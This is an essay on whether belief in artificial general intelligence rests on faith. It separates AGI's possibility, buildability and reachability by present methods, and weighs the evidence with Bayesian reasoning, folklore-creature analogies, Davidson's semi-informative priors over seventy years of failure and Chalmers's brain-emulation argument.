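# Is belief in artificial general intelligence a leap of faith? What human minds and toy AI systems are evidence for

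## The charge of faith and the three claims it can be aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, but critics question whether there is good reason to expect them to succeed. Put simply, the critics say that nobody has ever seen an AGI, so believing in it is like believing in leprechauns. Their opponents answer that nobody has seen even part of a leprechaun, whereas everybody has met human beings, who are generally intelligent, and many people use AI systems that already do some of what a human mind does.

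The leprechaun comparison is better than it looks. In folklore a leprechaun is a small man who mends shoes and guards a pot of gold. Small men, cobblers and gold all exist, but this doesn't help the believer, who has never shown that they come together in a single creature. A sceptic about AGI can object to the reply in the same way, by saying that people reason and programs play chess, but neither fact has anything to do with one machine that does everything. *AGI or Skynet Isn't Coming Anytime Soon* (2025), a blog post by the programmer AkitaOnRails, makes a similar comparison with unicorns. It argues that nobody can prove that unicorns don't exist or that AGI never will, so the burden of proof lies with whoever is promoting the claim.

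Since September 2026, people have disputed even the premise that nobody has seen an AGI. That month OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which helps the case of critics who call belief in AGI a faith. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that claims of arrival confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

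### What the words mean

Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AGI has already arrived, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* shows that his standard was low. He meant an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

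A system could hit the profit target without matching people at most of what they do, or match them without earning any money. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy goes further and separates AGI from human-level AI altogether, arguing that humans are not general intelligences. Defining AGI by the human range avoids both problems, because humans already meet that standard and it doesn't matter whether the standard is "general" in some deeper sense.

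Narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks but cannot transfer the skill to others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beats people at chess but cannot use that ability for anything else. A toy example is a system that shows some intelligent behaviour in a small or simplified setting and that someone offers as evidence about what a full-scale system could do. The two categories overlap, but a narrow system need not be a toy. A chess program that beats the world champion is a full-scale system, even though it only plays chess.

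An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. In mathematics such an argument is conclusive. The number 2, for example, proves that there is an even prime. Outside mathematics, the argument's strength depends on how closely the instance resembles the thing claimed. A woman who finishes a marathon proves that a human being can run one, but her finish is weaker evidence that her grandfather can.

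### Three versions of the charge

The bluntest version of the charge is that there is no evidence at all. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) gives the evidence as "None" for the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and goes on improving itself. The article extends this verdict to anyone who expects even mildly human-like AI.

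Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, are more careful. They start from a classification of the grounds on which people believe in important but unseen things. These include rationalist support, which comes from argument, and empiricist support, which comes from observation. They find neither behind belief in the Singularity and conclude that believers are fideists, people who hold a doctrine on faith. Fideism has had serious defenders in religion, including Kierkegaard, but Bringsjord and Bringsjord doubt that it deserves the same respect here. Selmer Bringsjord had conceded as early as 1992, without giving a date, that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Someone can therefore call belief in the Singularity a matter of faith and still expect a great deal of machines, so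 the dispute must be about something narrower than whether they will ever do anything clever.

Venkatesh Rao accepts that believers have evidence but says they extrapolate past it. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, calls AGI an "eschatological leap of faith", eschatology being the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes an ambitious claim (the bailey) and, under attack, retreats to a modest one that is easy to defend (the motte). Rao says believers leap from a series of mottes, which are particular AI successes, to the bailey of a machine with general intelligence. He compares them to someone who thinks that better and better airplanes will converge on a time machine. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is general in an exact sense. Rao thinks people go wrong by moving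 from that sense of "general" to general intelligence, which nobody has defined nearly as well.

The airplane comparison assumes what is in dispute, that AGI is a different kind of thing from the systems meant to lead to it. No one has ever seen a time machine, but humans are an existing example of general intelligence. (Rao would reject this reply, because he denies that humans are general intelligences.) Still, anyone who cites a run of improvements needs to explain why they lead to AGI and not merely to better versions of the same systems. Relatedly, larger models trained on more data have performed better, but that trend can stop. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025, as R&D World reports, that these "scaling laws" are empirical observations and not properties of the universe.

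The remaining version concerns the believers more than the belief. Kevin Kelly put it forward in 2017 in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, where he compares the expectation of superhuman AI to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members prayed for the return of the wartime aircraft that had dropped goods on their islands. He gets to religion by way of the no-evidence charge. The expected takeover, he argues, depends on five assumptions without evidence:

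- AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- It will become a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
- People can make human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence can solve most of humanity's problems.

Only the second and third bear on whether AGI could exist. Rejecting the other three would not make a machine that merely matched people any less likely.

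In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) calls the smarter-than-human machine that can do everything a dream, not a technology, and says that once one sees this, further parallels with conspiracy thinking appear. Scholars of religion had made a related argument earlier. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, by Geraci, traces the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse. More anecdotally, Tech Policy Press recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI!"

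All of that can be true even if AGI is possible. Rao likens AGI to the philosopher's stone, and alchemy is a good test of how much the social charge proves. Alchemists kept secrets and promised endless life, and their furnaces could never have turned a base metal into gold. But physicists have since made tiny quantities of gold from bismuth in a particle accelerator. It would have been wrong to conclude from the alchemists' behaviour that transmutation was impossible, or from its possibility that their furnaces could do it.

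### Three claims about AGI

The alchemy case already contains the distinction that people debating AGI most often miss. AGI is *possible in principle* if no law of logic or nature rules it out. It is *buildable on computers* if people could construct it as software on physical computers with resources they could obtain. It is *reachable by present methods* if extending the techniques now in use will produce it.

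Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. If present methods will produce AGI, then it is buildable, and if it is buildable, then it is possible. It is therefore inconsistent to think AGI more likely to be reachable by present methods than to be buildable on computers, or more likely to be buildable than to be possible in principle. Someone could coherently put the probabilities at 99 per cent for possible, 85 for buildable and 15 for reachable. Evidence against present methods need not lower the other two figures much, but a proof that AGI is impossible would reduce all three to zero.

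People nevertheless confuse these claims. They argue that a thinking physical system is possible because brains are physical, and conclude that programmers can write a thinking program. They argue that some computer could run such a program, and conclude that today's language models are turning into it. They also take the failures of today's models as evidence that no such system could ever exist.

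A comparison with unicorns invites that last mistake, but AkitaOnRails concludes only that AGI will not happen "under the current architecture" and needs some new discovery first, which could take two years or twenty. A good deal of expert doubt has the same target. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* relays a New York Times report in which many scientists say that nobody will reach AGI without a new idea, which could arrive tomorrow but would then need years of development. These doubts count only against the claim that AGI is *reachable by present methods*. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a conclusion about a date, because it finds no evidence that the necessary breakthroughs are close.

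Kelly's doubts fall mostly on the middle claim. He grants that any kind of computer could reproduce human thinking given unlimited time and memory, but objects that real machines have limited amounts of both. He argues that getting very human-like thought at a workable speed would require something very like human tissue, and that it would then be cheaper to have a baby. This may or may not be right, but it is an argument about cost and speed, and Kelly concedes that such a machine is possible in principle. He concedes more in his closing pages, where he says the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero.

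### How much belief the evidence supports

Probability theory can make "no evidence" and "faith" less vague. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts against the hypothesis. Cobblers are just as common in a world without leprechauns as in a world with them, so meeting one has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence for leprechauns.

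Bayes' rule, in its odds form, tells a reasoner what to do with the ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a woman starts at odds of 1 to 4 that AGI can be built on computers, a probability of 20 per cent. She then learns something three times as probable if it can be built as if it can't, which raises her odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If she claims on this evidence to be 95 per cent sure, she is giving odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds from 1 to 4 takes a ratio of 76, and her evidence had a ratio of only 3.

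That gap is what "faith" can usefully mean: confidence that exceeds what the ratios support. It comes in degrees, and it is compatible with having some evidence, even quite good evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superhuman AI and fears it, holds to much the same standard. Interviewed by Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he called Bayes's theorem a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition. The comparison suggests that nobody gets well-calibrated confidence for free, just as nobody gets work out of an engine for free. (A person is well calibrated if about 99 in 100 of the things she holds at 99 per cent turn out true.)

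Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Ten demonstrations of the same program are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The rule also doesn't set the starting odds. Someone who starts at a million to one against a hypothesis needs a combined ratio of a million to reach even odds. Comparing AGI to leprechauns is partly a claim about what the starting odds should be, and so is demanding that believers carry the burden of proof.

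The same observation can also have a different ratio for each of the three claims. Suppose a language model passes a hard examination. This adds little support for the claim that AGI is possible in principle, which most of its supporters accept on other grounds. It bears directly on the claim about present methods, but how strongly depends on how probable a pass would have been if those methods were not going to lead to AGI. Marcus thinks models can often game such tests. If he's right, a pass was fairly likely either way, and the ratio is close to 1 however high the score.

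The social charge has a legitimate use here. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that commentators assumed the people making the technology must know best. Suppose that employees of AI companies would predict superintelligence whether or not it was coming, because the culture around them rewards the prediction. Then the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should ignore it. But ignoring it only returns her to her starting odds and gives her no reason to go below them.

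Sceptics can also be more confident than the likelihood ratios justify. AkitaOnRails calls it a certainty that the present architecture cannot reach AGI. Certainty corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite number of finite ratios can produce, so it would require a proof. According to the post, the AI laboratory DeepMind has supplied one, on the grounds that a system able to solve any problem would need a causal model of all problems, which nobody can give it. But an AGI only has to match human beings, who have no such model either.

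## How claims about folkloric creatures are tested, and whether AGI fails the same tests

Almost everyone is sure that leprechauns don't exist, though nobody has proved it. People have told stories about them for centuries, but no museum has a body or even a tooth. The stories by themselves are weak evidence, because people would probably tell them even if leprechauns didn't exist, as they do with giants and talking foxes.

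The lack of leprechaun bones is stronger evidence against leprechauns in Ireland than it would be on the floor of the Pacific. People have farmed the island for thousands of years, and people digging in its bogs have found human bodies more than two thousand years old. They would have noticed leprechaun remains even though they weren't looking for them. Law (2015), in *Science, reason and skepticism*, gives a simpler example of the same reasoning. If a friend says he has a real elephant in his trouser pocket and there is no enormous bulge, it is reasonable to disbelieve him without doing any science first.

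Leprechauns also fit badly with biology. Animals have ancestors and belong to breeding populations, but the leprechaun of the stories is male and lives alone. He also vanishes when his captor looks away, which no known animal can do. His small size isn't a problem, because in 2003 archaeologists found the bones of *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, on the Indonesian island of Flores.

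### When disbelief is the right response

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism* argues that it can be reasonable to reject a claim nobody can disprove. Some people disagree, saying that because nobody can prove a negative, the most anyone should say about leprechauns is that they don't know. That standard would rule out far too much, since nobody has a deductive proof that the dodo is extinct. Nor can anyone disprove the theory that undetectable elves with sticky shoes cause gravity, yet it would be a mistake to stay agnostic about the elves for that reason. Similarly, AkitaOnRails is right that nobody can prove AGI will never exist, but this is no reason to expect it.

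The encyclopedia also gives a list of conditions from Michael Martin, a philosopher who defended atheism. According to Martin, a person is justified in believing that X does not exist if:

- all the available evidence for X has turned out to be inadequate;
- X is the sort of thing that would presumably leave adequate evidence if it existed;
- serious efforts to defeat that presumption have failed;
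- people have comprehensively examined the area where the evidence would appear;
- there are no acceptable reasons to believe in X for the sake of the benefits.

Leprechauns meet all of these, or near enough. (They are good for Irish tourism, but a tourist board can have the benefit without the belief.)

Michael Scriven argued against belief in God in *Primary Philosophy* (1966). As Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion* summarises him, children who outgrow Santa Claus don't first prove that he doesn't exist. They come to see that there is not the slightest reason to think he does, and the proper response is to disbelieve rather than suspend judgement. The University of Colorado's notes on *Michael Scriven's "The Presumption of Atheism"* report that he took "faith" to mean confidence in something, which is compatible with reason as long as there is evidence to support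 it.

Believers can reply by offering evidence. In *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*, Copan cites the existence of objective morality, among other things, as evidence for God. People who expect AGI point to human beings as evidence. Believers can also reply that disbelief is itself a belief. Michael Antony argues in Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence* that atheists who say all beliefs need evidence can't exempt their own.

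Antony's point seems right, and it shows what is missing from the Santa Claus argument. If nobody has ever explored a certain cave, there is no evidence that an undescribed species of beetle lives there, but it would be silly to conclude that none does. Scriven's rule works for Santa Claus because plenty of people have been awake on Christmas Eve and should have seen something if he existed. The fact that they didn't is evidence against him.

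### How much a failed search proves

The more likely a search was to succeed, the more its failure should lower someone's confidence that the creature exists. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a creature lives in a certain wood. She searches the wood thoroughly enough to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the creature if it is there, and she finds nothing.

There are two ways this could have happened. The creature may be there and she missed it, which had a probability of 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. Or it may not be there, in which case she was bound to find nothing, and this had a probability of 0.90 × 1, or 0.90. So the probability that the creature is there after all is

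0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 per cent. Had her search been so poor that it would find the creature only 10 per cent of the time, she would have gone from 10 per cent to about 9.1, which is hardly worth the walk. A second search as good as the thorough one would take her from 1.1 per cent to about 0.1, provided that it didn't have the same blind spots. If the creature lives underground and she only ever looks in the trees, she can search all year and learn nothing.

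In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober used this kind of reasoning to assess the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example is fossils. If two species have a common ancestor, then intermediate forms once lived, and finding a fossil of one would favour common ancestry over separate origins. Failing to find one must then favour separate origins, at least slightly. But very few animals leave fossils, so the failure is nearly as probable if the intermediates lived as if they didn't, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The slogan is therefore false if taken literally, but it is a reasonable rule of thumb in cases like this. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Econlib quotes, agrees that in probability theory absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, though it may be very weak.

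Sober also uses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes let through any fish ten inches long or shorter. Every fish he catches is longer than that. He has learned nothing about whether the lake has smaller fish, because he would have caught none either way.

Some believers make their claims untestable on purpose. In *The Dragon in My Garage* (Sagan, 1995), a man claims to keep a fire-breathing dragon in his garage. A visitor sees only a ladder, some paint cans and an old tricycle, and the man explains that the dragon is invisible. She suggests putting flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but he says the dragon floats. He also says that an infrared sensor won't detect its fire because the fire is heatless, and that spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan asks how this dragon differs from no dragon at all.

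The tests ruled out the man's original claim, since a dragon with a visible body and hot fire would have been detected. He now uses the same word for a different claim, which nobody would have found very credible if he had started with it. McGinn, in *Irreligious Belief*, considers a dragon owner who demands that the doubter at least be agnostic, since she can't prove him wrong. But a hypothesis gains no support from passing tests it could not fail, so she can remain as doubtful as she was before he spoke.

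Sagan says that the visitor would have to admit something was there if footprints appeared in the flour while she watched, or if the infrared detector went off the scale. If many people reported dragons, but the footprints only appeared when no sceptic was looking, he would still tentatively reject the hypothesis and wait for better data.

Someone who predicts AGI for a certain year, and who blames the chips when the year passes, then the data, then the funding, is explaining away failure like the man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. The claim that people will build AGI *one day* is especially open to this abuse, because no finite number of failures contradicts it. Failures can still make it less probable, however, whereas finding no heat doesn't make a dragon with heatless fire any less probable.

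### Animals that turned up after all

People who doubted folkloric creatures have sometimes been wrong. In the 1750s Erik Pontoppidan, the bishop of Bergen, described the kraken, a Norwegian sea monster about a mile and a half around that sailors could mistake for a group of islands. A century later the Danish zoologist Japetus Steenstrup used a beak from a stranded animal to identify the giant squid, which most scholars think inspired at least some of the stories. People could still doubt the animal's size until the 1870s, when fishermen in Newfoundland brought in a complete specimen and a local clergyman, Moses Harvey, photographed it.

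Nobody photographed a living giant squid in its natural habitat until 2004, almost 150 years after Steenstrup named it, even though zoologists knew it existed and several expeditions had looked for it. So for most of history, sailors' failure to bring one home was weak evidence against its existence, for the same reason that the missing fossils were. But nobody has found the bishop's kraken, which was supposed to look like islands. The largest known giant squid are about 13 metres long.

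The okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs, lives in the forests of the Congo. European readers first heard of something like it in 1890, when the explorer Henry Morton Stanley reported that people in the forest knew of an animal like a donkey. Harry Johnston, a British administrator in Uganda, heard more from Mbuti people and in 1900 sent two strips of skin to London. The zoologist Philip Sclater thought they came from a new kind of horse. A whole skin and two skulls arrived the next year and showed that the animal belonged with the giraffes. The Mbuti hunted the okapi, so it was never folklore to them. Europeans lacked evidence because they had not visited the part of the forest where it lived or asked people who had been there.

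Naturalists doubted the platypus even when they had a specimen. In 1799, George Shaw of the British Museum described a dried skin from Australia and admitted that he could not help suspecting a hoax, because it looked as if someone had attached a duck's bill to a small furry animal. Sailors sometimes brought home mermaids that a craftsman had made by sewing half a monkey to half a fish, so a single odd skin was about what a forger would produce. More skins followed, and then whole animals preserved in spirits. Anatomists could dissect these and examine the internal organs, which a forger could not have faked.

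In all three cases, bodies settled the question, not arguments about what was likely. The doubters may still have been reasonable, since a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ptolemy, who had mastered the astronomy of his day and was justified in thinking that the Sun goes round the Earth. Shaw was also justified in his suspicions, but he still published a description of the animal.

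These cases do little to support belief in leprechauns, because a small man living in an Irish field would be much easier to find than a squid in the deep ocean. They are also a biased sample. People remember the okapi and forget the hundreds of rumoured animals that were never found, so nobody can estimate from a few famous discoveries how often such rumours are true.

### What is wrong with unicorns

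Creatures of folklore can fail to exist for different reasons. A leprechaun who vanishes at will would break laws of nature, and an incorporeal dragon with heatless fire may not even make sense. But a horse with a horn on its forehead would break no law, and some rhinoceroses do have a single horn on their noses. No lineage of horses happened to evolve that way, so the case against unicorns has to rest on people having looked at a great many horses without finding one with a horn.

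In 1933 the American biologist W. Franklin Dove produced a one-horned bull by moving a newborn calf's two horn buds to the middle of its forehead, where they grew together into a single horn. The bull wasn't a unicorn, and the same operation wouldn't work on a horse, which has no horn buds. But someone who said in 1932 that a one-horned bull couldn't exist, because nobody had ever seen one, would have been proved wrong within a year.

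Saul Kripke thought that there could not have been unicorns, even if the world had been full of one-horned horses. He argued in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, that words such as "tiger" name a particular species with a particular inner structure, which people pick out from actual specimens. Something that looked just like a tiger but was a reptile inside would therefore not be a tiger. If "unicorn" is a word of this kind, the stories don't fix what it names, because they describe only how unicorns look. Two unrelated species could both fit the description, and nothing would determine which of them were the unicorns. Kripke concluded that no possible animal counts as a unicorn. His argument is mostly about naming, since it leaves open whether horses could have had horns and denies only that anyone could correctly call them "unicorns" on the basis of the stories. It has no counterpart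 for AGI, because "AGI" applies to anything that can do what humans can do, whatever it is like inside.

### A claim about what can be made

The main difference between believing in leprechauns and believing in AGI is that leprechauns are supposed to exist now, in Ireland, while AGI is supposed to be something people could build on computers. Failing to find a leprechaun is therefore evidence against leprechauns, but the absence of AGI today doesn't show that it can't be built.

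If leprechauns exist, there should already be specimens, so the lack of them counts against the claim. A technology that nobody has yet invented has no specimens, whether or not it is possible. In 1932 there would have been no one-horned bulls of Dove's kind whether or not his operation was going to work. For the same reason, the absence of AGI in 1900 is not evidence that AGI is impossible.

Martin's conditions therefore need some changes before they apply to AGI. The condition that X would leave evidence "if it existed" has to become the condition that people would have built X by now if they could. The area where evidence would appear becomes a collection of possible designs instead of a place such as Ireland. Nobody has comprehensively examined those designs, and there are vastly more of them than there are places to search in Ireland.

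### Seventy years of failure

Critics have a good reply, which is that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. If AGI were possible, one might think that seventy years of work, a great deal of money and some very clever people would have produced it by now. On this view, each attempt searched part of the space of possible designs, and none found AGI.

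Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, offers a way to work out how much this counts against AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He uses only comparisons with other technologies, the fact that people have not yet succeeded, and the amount of effort they have put in, measured in years, researchers' work or computing power. He ignores how AI systems work.

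He starts from a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It applies to an event that has the same unknown chance of happening at each trial, when every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). For AGI this gives silly results. It implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

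Davidson therefore lets the user choose the first-year chance, *f*. In the simplest version of his model, which measures effort in years alone,

chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

where *n* is the number of years that have failed so far. Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule back. If *f* is 1/300, then after 70 failures the chance for the next year is 1/370. A useful feature of the rule is that a first-year chance of 1/300 implies even odds of success within 299 years, and a first-year chance of 1/10 implies even odds within nine. So a pioneer who used 1/10 in 1956 thought AGI would probably arrive by 1965.

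This version of the rule assumes that AGI is possible. To test the critic's answer, one has to add the hypothesis that it isn't. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave 50 per cent to "possible" and 50 per cent to "impossible". If AGI is impossible, then 70 years of failure were certain. If it is possible, the probability of 70 failures comes from multiplying together the chances of failing in each year. With *f* at 1/300, that is

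299/300 × 300/301 × … × 368/369 = 299/369 ≈ 0.81

because everything in between cancels. So the probability that AGI is possible falls from 50 per cent to 0.81/(0.81 + 1), or about 45 per cent. With *f* at 1/10 the product is only 9/79, or about 0.11, and "possible" falls to about 10 per cent.

| First-year chance *f* | Even odds of success within | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | "Possible" after 70 failures |
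|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 years | 11% | 10% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 41% | 29% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 59% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 81% | 45% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 93% | 48% |

These numbers are illustrative. The starting figure of 50 per cent is an assumption, nobody knows the right value of *f*, and the count of 70 failures assumes that nobody has built AGI yet, which some people now dispute. Davidson ran a similar calculation that started "impossible" at 20 per cent and counted failures up to 2020. The probability of "impossible" rose to 23 per cent when *f* was 1/300, and to 67 per cent when *f* was 1/10.

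The critic's answer is therefore strong against anyone who thought AGI would be easy, but it has little force against someone who always thought it would take centuries. In the same way, failing to find a giant squid from a rowing boat is only weak evidence against the view that giant squid live a thousand metres down.

Much therefore depends on whether high values of *f* are reasonable. Davidson prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and would pick 1/300 if he had to choose. One of his reasons is that he considers the shifts towards "impossible" implausibly large when *f* is above 1/20. This reasoning seems backwards. If someone's starting view implies that 70 failures would be strong evidence of impossibility, they should accept that result rather than change the view to avoid it.

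His other reasons are better. He looks at ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop, and lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the bias in a list of successes, he gets a conservative estimate for *f* of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He also cites a finding by the research group AI Impacts that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak. Because *f* is the chance of success assuming AGI is possible, technologies that turned out to be feasible are the right comparison.

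Someone who has no idea what *f* is can divide her probability among several values. Suppose she starts with 50 per cent on "impossible" and splits the rest equally among first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 70 failures, her probability that AGI is possible is about 35 per cent. Given that AGI is possible, the probability that *f* was 1/10, the most optimistic value, has dropped from a third to about 7 per cent, while the probability that it was 1/1000 has risen to 57 per cent.

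#### Which years count

The calculation also depends on when the search began. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. If no earlier attempt could have worked, the failures of the 1960s, like the empty net in Eddington's lake, are not evidence of impossibility. Counting only the 26 years since 2000, someone who used 1/10 would still put "possible" at about 20 per cent, twice the earlier figure.

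A critic could argue for an earlier start date, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Davidson tries a start in 5000 BC. He gives early years less weight than recent ones, because technology then changed so slowly, and finds that all the years before 1956 add the equivalent of between 139 and 220 modern ones. With *f* at 1/300, this would lower "possible" to between 34 and 37 per cent. The seven thousand years don't lower it further because nobody could have made much progress in most of them.

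A more basic objection is that building AGI is nothing like making repeated random draws. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer on Davidson's report, describes his model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the explainer replied that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the approach useless.

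Davidson admits that a constant chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, so that success is very unlikely in the early years. After a few decades, the two models' estimates of the chance of success in the next year were within a factor of two of each other. He concludes that his results depend on the inputs and not on the assumption of repeated trials. That answers half of the complaint. The commenter has a point about the other half, *f*, because nobody measured the chance of building AGI in 1956 and the table shows how much the results depend on *f*.

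The failures are evidence about whether AGI can be built on computers, since "impossible" in the calculation means that nobody will ever build it, however long they try. AGI could be possible in principle even if it can't be built on computers. The 70 years of failures also include older methods. For decades many researchers wrote out rules for machines to follow, and the large neural networks that now dominate the field became practical only in the 2010s, so a critic has perhaps 15 years of failure to cite against them.

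Davidson concludes that the failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who is very confident of AGI within a few years, but do little to show that it is very unlikely over a longer period. In 2021 he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with other plausible inputs giving 1 to 18 per cent. The version of his model that counts only years, with *f* at 1/300, gives about 4 per cent. His figure is higher mainly because he puts equal weight on versions that count researchers' work and computing power, both of which he expected to grow quickly. He adds that an estimate far below 5 per cent must come mainly from having expected, before anyone started work on AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

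Davidson's method counts the effort to build AGI, but the only result it records is whether anyone has succeeded. It leaves out partial progress, which matters a great deal to both sides. By that standard, Johnston's search for the okapi was a failure in 1900, because he had two strips of its skin but no okapi. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his framework and notes that some people consider evidence about how close researchers have come to be the most important evidence.

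## What the human example proves

The search for the okapi ended when a skin and two skulls reached London. People who expect AGI say they have had a specimen all along, because human beings are generally intelligent and nobody doubts that human beings exist. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. Human beings are physical systems.
3. What one physical system does, another can do.
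4. Therefore an artificial system can have general intelligence.

Most philosophers hold that whatever is actual is possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*. So if human beings have general intelligence, general intelligence is possible. This alone doesn't show that AGI is possible, because AGI has to be artificial, and human beings all grew from embryos.

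The premise that human beings are physical systems closes most of this gap. Suppose someone assembled atoms into an exact copy of a living woman. If she is wholly physical, the copy could do whatever she can, since atoms behave the same way whoever assembles them. The copy would be artificial and would match a human at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how to make such a copy, but that doesn't matter for the claim that AGI is possible in principle.

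The premise that any physical system can do what another does is false. A wristwatch can't digest a sandwich, though a stomach can. The argument about the copied woman needs only the weaker premise that the same parts in the same arrangement will do the same things. Concluding that AGI can be built on computers requires a much stronger premise, that a computer can do what a brain does with resources people could obtain. Human beings are not examples of a computer doing this. A brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts in a brain, but not how much power it would need on a chip.

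### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives two more careful versions of the argument in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. He argues that such a system will exist "before long", meaning within centuries, unless something prevents it.

One version relies on brain emulation. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument goes:

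- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The other organs of the body appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to except the brain. The last premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a person does.

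The premise about capacity is the doubtful one. Chalmers defends it by saying that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes to any level of accuracy, and that a close enough simulation of those processes emulates any machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. Only the second point has much bearing on whether emulation is practical. Simulating every atom in a brain would take far more computing power than exists, so a practical emulation has to leave out some detail, and nobody knows how much it can leave out.

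The argument has some force even if its premises are uncertain. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the brain is a machine, a 70 per cent chance that people can emulate it if it is, and a 95 per cent chance that the emulation would count as AI. Then she should give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 65 per cent. Her estimate can be higher if she thinks people might reach AGI by some other route.

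Some of the best-known critics of AI reject one of these premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human beings are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers thinks all three are wrong, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on their being wrong. Penrose believes the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

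On this reply, AGI remains possible in principle, but we can no longer claim that it could be built on computers, because a device of Penrose's kind would not be software. Someone who wants to show that a data centre could do what a brain does therefore needs a different answer to Penrose. Whether brains are computable is a question for theory.

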